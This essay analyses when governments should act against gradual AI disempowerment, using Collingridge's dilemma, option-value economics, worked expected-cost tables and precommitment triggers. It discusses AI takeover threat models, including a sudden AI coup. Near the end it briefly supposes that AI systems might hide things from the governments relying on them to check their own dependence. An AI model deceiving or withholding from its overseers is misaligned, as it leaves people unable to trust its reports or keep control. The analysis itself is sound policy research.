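Tom Davidson argues that most work on gradual disempowerment can be left until later, and he contrasts it with a sudden seizure of power. If AI systems or a small group of people are preparing a coup, the danger may become obvious only when it is too late to stop them, so the defences have to be ready beforehand. Gradual disempowerment would unfold over years, so people could study it as it happens and respond more effectively than they could today, with help from capable AI if that AI is not badly misaligned. And if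 everyone were about to lose their influence, they would all have a strong reason to prevent it.

Acting early can also do damage. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI might make much better decisions than people, in which case refusing to hand decisions over could be a serious mistake. Early rules may also fit a technology badly. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives the example of a 1984 US law against computer fraud under which, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer.

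The argument is strongest as advice for someone choosing whether to work on coups or slow harms. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because people can only watch a harm unfold if somebody has recorded earlier conditions. A survey in 2035 of how often officials overrule AI advice would mean little without a figure for 2026.

Kulveit and colleagues give the main reply, which is that gradual disempowerment could undermine the ways societies normally correct their mistakes and leave people unable to recover. If a government discovered in 2045 that it could no longer check AI advice, it would need experts to rebuild that skill and voters with enough power to insist on it, and it might have neither.

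*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* calls the point of no return a "reversibility threshold". Institutions can still pay to rebuild human expertise before this point, but afterwards rebuilding would cost so much for so long that no institution would choose it over using AI. Nobody has measured where the threshold lies, and it would probably move as AI improves and institutions delegate more to it.

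Waiting for clearer evidence is reasonably safe while people can still take back the decisions they have delegated to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that delegation alone does not remove this ability, so whether people still have it matters more than how much work AI does.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Davidson expects society to learn about the risks faster than it loses the power to act on them. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that societies usually lose that power as they learn. While a technology is new, people can steer it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

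Forty years of experience suggest that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Parson finds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that governments have done well when they understood how a harm came about, even if the technology was new. For example, they let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards. Parson adds that this counts as success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

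Governments have also controlled some risks they understood poorly, such as those of nuclear power and aviation. These involve a limited number of expert operators and failures that everyone dreads, so few people oppose strict safety rules. Slow AI harms have neither feature. Parson finds that risks are hardest to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is loosely defined, and gives AI as an example of a loosely defined technology.

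*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that an early intervention based on poor information might prevent a harm, while a later one based on good information might no longer work. A government that waits for proof could therefore have good reason not to act by the time it gets it.

Collingridge's remedies for his dilemma included keeping several options open and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of putting a mistake right. A ministry that buys AI from three suppliers and keeps staff who can decide appeals has a lower control cost than one that gives all its work to a single system. Collingridge did not conclude that governments should act early on guesswork, and Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies.

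### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper, and Claude Henry in another, worked out the value of keeping a choice open when an action can't be undone and people will later learn more about whether it was wise. Building on a wild valley is an example of such an action.

Suppose a ministry could close the school that trains its human caseworkers and leave the work to AI. It could never reopen the school, because the teachers would have gone. In ten years, the ministry will know whether the AI is reliable. From then on, having closed the school will be worth $10 million if the AI is reliable and will cost $6 million if it isn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and keeping the school counts as zero.

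If the ministry decides today, it expects closure to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = $2 million, so it closes the school. If it waits, it will close the school only if the AI proves reliable, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = $5 million on average. The $3 million difference is the option value of waiting, so the ministry should keep the school open unless closing it now would save more than that over the ten years.

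Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, where E means the average over everything that might happen:

option value = E[max(keep, close)] − max(E[keep], E[close])

The first term is the value of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the value of choosing now. The difference is never negative, but it is zero if nobody learns anything by waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The argument is therefore weaker for some parts of gradual disempowerment. Researchers could use ten years of data to find out whether officials can still detect bad advice, but not whether a loss of influence will be permanent.

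#### When the precaution is hard to undo

In the school example, option value favours caution about AI. It can equally favour delaying a precaution, if the precaution is the step that nobody can undo. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) describes how the sunk cost of a policy is a reason to wait, while lasting damage is a reason to act.

Pindyck's example is a policy that would end emissions of a pollutant at a cost of $2 billion, none of it recoverable. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis finds that the benefits exceed the cost by $500 million, so the government should go ahead. But in ten years it will learn whether each ton of the pollutant does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and the policy is worth its cost only at the higher figure. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion in policy costs and adds $1.24 billion in pollution damage, so waiting is slightly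 better. Small changes to the inputs can reverse this:

| Assumptions | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | Wait | $87 million |
| The pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2% | Act now | $162 million |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 per ton instead of $10 or $30 | Wait | $506 million |
| Both changes | Wait | $341 million |

Surprisingly, the reason to wait is stronger in the third row, even though the worst case is worse. The average damage is unchanged, and waiting saves the government $2 billion if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. However, the example assumes that the policy would still work in ten years. If people might pass a point of no return before then, the worst case matters much more.

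The economist Charles Sims notes that in models of this kind, sunk costs and inflexible politics often matter more than irreversible environmental damage. A tax on AI revenue is hard to reverse, so it is worth waiting for clearer evidence before adopting one, but this is not a reason to delay drills without AI.

### A two-stage example

Waiting can have value because it keeps options open, but that doesn't establish whether it is worth the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harm of 100 has a 20% chance of happening. A government can prevent it by acting now, at a loss of 5. If it waits and the harm isn't coming, it loses nothing. If the harm is coming, a timely warning would let the government repair the problem at a loss of 10, but without one it would lose the full 100.

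Let w be the chance of a timely warning if the harm is coming. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.2 × [10w + 100(1 − w)] = 20 − 18w

This is less than 5 only if w is above 15/18, or about 83%. To see why the figure is so high, suppose five countries face this risk and one of them will suffer the harm. If all five act now, they spend 25 in total. If all five wait, the total is 10 with a timely warning and 100 without one, so waiting is better only if the warning is very dependable.

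The table shows how high w must be for waiting to win when one input is half or twice as large and the rest stay the same:

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm (20%) | 56% | 97% |
| Cost of acting now (5) | 97% | 56% |
| Size of the harm (100) | 63% | 92% |
| Cost of repair after a timely warning (10) | 79% | 94% |

The threshold depends most on the probability of the harm and the cost of acting now, and an extreme value of either can settle the question alone. If the probability is below the break-even value of 5%, waiting is better even if no warning ever comes. If the probability is above 50%, or if acting now costs less than 2, acting now is better even if a warning is certain. Between these extremes, the decision depends on w, which can change the expected cost of waiting from 20 to 2.

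The example assumes that early action always works, which favours acting now. If early action prevented the harm only half the time, and the government could still respond to a warning in the other half, waiting would be better whenever w was above 56%. False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the government has a 10% chance of paying for a repair when no harm is coming, the original threshold rises from 83% to 88%.

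People can easily overestimate w if they judge it by how well institutions usually cope. Suppose governments are attentive in 80% of futures, where the harm has a 5% chance and a warning would come in time 95% of the time. In the other 20%, governments are inattentive, the harm has an 80% chance, and a warning would come in time only 30% of the time. The overall probability of harm is still 20%. In the futures where harm is coming, the warning is timely only 43% of the time, because most of those futures have inattentive governments. The average over all futures is 82%, which makes waiting look almost as good as acting.

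### What makes a timely warning more or less likely

For slow AI harms, w depends on how fast institutions adopt AI, how well people measure the effects, how hard it is to withdraw, and whether governments can act on what they learn.

AI adoption has been fast. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), citing work from 2024, reports that the rollout of generative AI outpaced policy and that many risks became apparent only after the systems were in wide use. The International AI Safety Report found that by early 2026 more than half of working-age people in some countries used AI. These figures don't show how much people depend on AI, since an office where everyone uses it may still be able to manage without it.

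In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two months later, new powers over AI models took effect under the European Union's AI Act.

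The June order shows that a government can act against specific AI models without waiting for years of evidence. It is much weaker evidence that a government can act this early against slow harms, because it did not require any American institution to rely less on AI. The federal government had also been slow to act on transparency and auditing, as Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May.

Good measurement helps only if somebody acts on it. The losses Americans reported from cyber-enabled crime doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, even though the FBI published the figures throughout. AI caused only part of that increase. Loss of influence is harder to measure than stolen money. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly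 defines gradual disempowerment, even for armed forces alone.

Dependence weakens the case for waiting because it makes a timely warning less likely and raises the cost of repair. In the two-stage example, if repair costs 25 instead of 10, waiting is no better than acting now, even when a warning is certain. Collingridge thought competition made dependence worse, because rivals focus on improving the technology they already share and stop exploring alternatives.

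All three conditions have to hold. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the indicators reveal the harm early enough, an 80% chance that the government then acts, and a 70% chance that institutions can still withdraw. Then w is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. For w to reach 83%, each condition would need a probability of about 94% if all three were equally likely.

The help Davidson hopes to get from AI could raise all three. AI could analyse more data than any statistics office and teach officials skills they had lost. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* suggests that automated oversight may become necessary anyway, because people can't check so many systems by hand. But a government that uses AI to check whether it relies too much on AI needs honest answers, and AI's help is least dependable in futures where AI systems or their makers have something to hide.

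### Promising in advance to act

Instead of paying for everything now or simply waiting, a government can promise to take a specific step if a specific indicator passes a set level. For example, a law might require a ministry to restore a human team for decisions made with AI advice if, two years in a row, officials approve more than half of the errors planted in that advice. The government avoids most of the cost if the harm never appears. It also settles the argument over when to act before companies and departments have built their work around AI and have more to lose from the outcome.

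Such a promise can fail because the level it sets was wrong from the start. Genus and Stirling cite Collingridge's example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points for human influence as an open question, so the first levels anyone chose would be guesses.

The level also has to allow for the time a response takes. Suppose a ministry needs 50 trained caseworkers to rebuild a human service, loses five a year, and would take four years to pass a law and start hiring. It has to act while it still has 70 caseworkers, because 20 will leave in the meantime. If losses speed up to ten a year, acting at 70 would be too late, and the level should have been 90.

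Governments also move thresholds that become inconvenient. European Union rules limit budget deficits to 3% of economic output, and countries that exceed the limit face corrective measures and possible fines. When France and Germany exceeded it, finance ministers suspended the procedure against them in November 2003, and the member states loosened the rules in 2005. The indicator had worked, but France and Germany were among the countries responsible for enforcing the rules.

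People can dispute the measurement a rule depends on instead of the rule itself. Parson describes fisheries research which found that, when the number of remaining fish is uncertain, political pressure favours estimates that allow larger catches. Even a clear event can fall outside the agreed wording. The June order against Anthropic's models looked like the kind of restriction the Forecasting Research Institute had asked about, but it did not count because the question concerned initial releases and the models were already on the market.

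An indicator can also look healthy because it measures the wrong thing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* imagines a public register where citizens challenge AI decisions. People feel reassured when they see that auditors have reviewed their complaints, but the auditors are AI systems too, and almost no challenge succeeds. A promise to act based on the number of complaints reviewed would never take effect. A promise based on how many decisions people overturn might, although few successful challenges could also mean that the decisions were good.

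Some of these problems have partial remedies. An independent statistics office could take the readings. The law could make the step automatic unless parliament votes to stop it, so that opponents would no longer benefit from delay. It could also begin with small, reversible steps at low readings, so that a false alarm would do little harm. Parson likewise argues that governments acting on weak knowledge need controls they can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. This means giving more authority to technical bodies, which Parson acknowledges would reduce democratic accountability. That is awkward here because the purpose is to protect people's influence over government.

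A promise to act is also worth little if the step has become impossible by the time it is due. In the calculation above, suppose an automatic law raises the chance that the government acts from 80% to 95%. That alone lifts w only from 50% to 60%. If the government also keeps enough trained staff to raise the chance of successful withdrawal from 70% to 95%, w reaches 81%. Suppose these preparations cost 1:

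| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait without preparing | 10.9 |
| Prepare, then wait | 6.4 |
| Act now, at a cost of 5 | 5 |
| Act now, at a cost of 8 | 8 |

Preparing is much better than waiting, and it becomes the best choice if acting now costs 8 instead of 5. But preparation has to start before the staff a ministry needs to keep have left. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly warns that delaying action for lack of evidence could leave governments less able to act. It recommends starting with rules about process, which give governments better information for later decisions. For slow AI harms, the first such rules could require ministries to record which decisions they have handed to AI and to test each year whether their staff could take them back.
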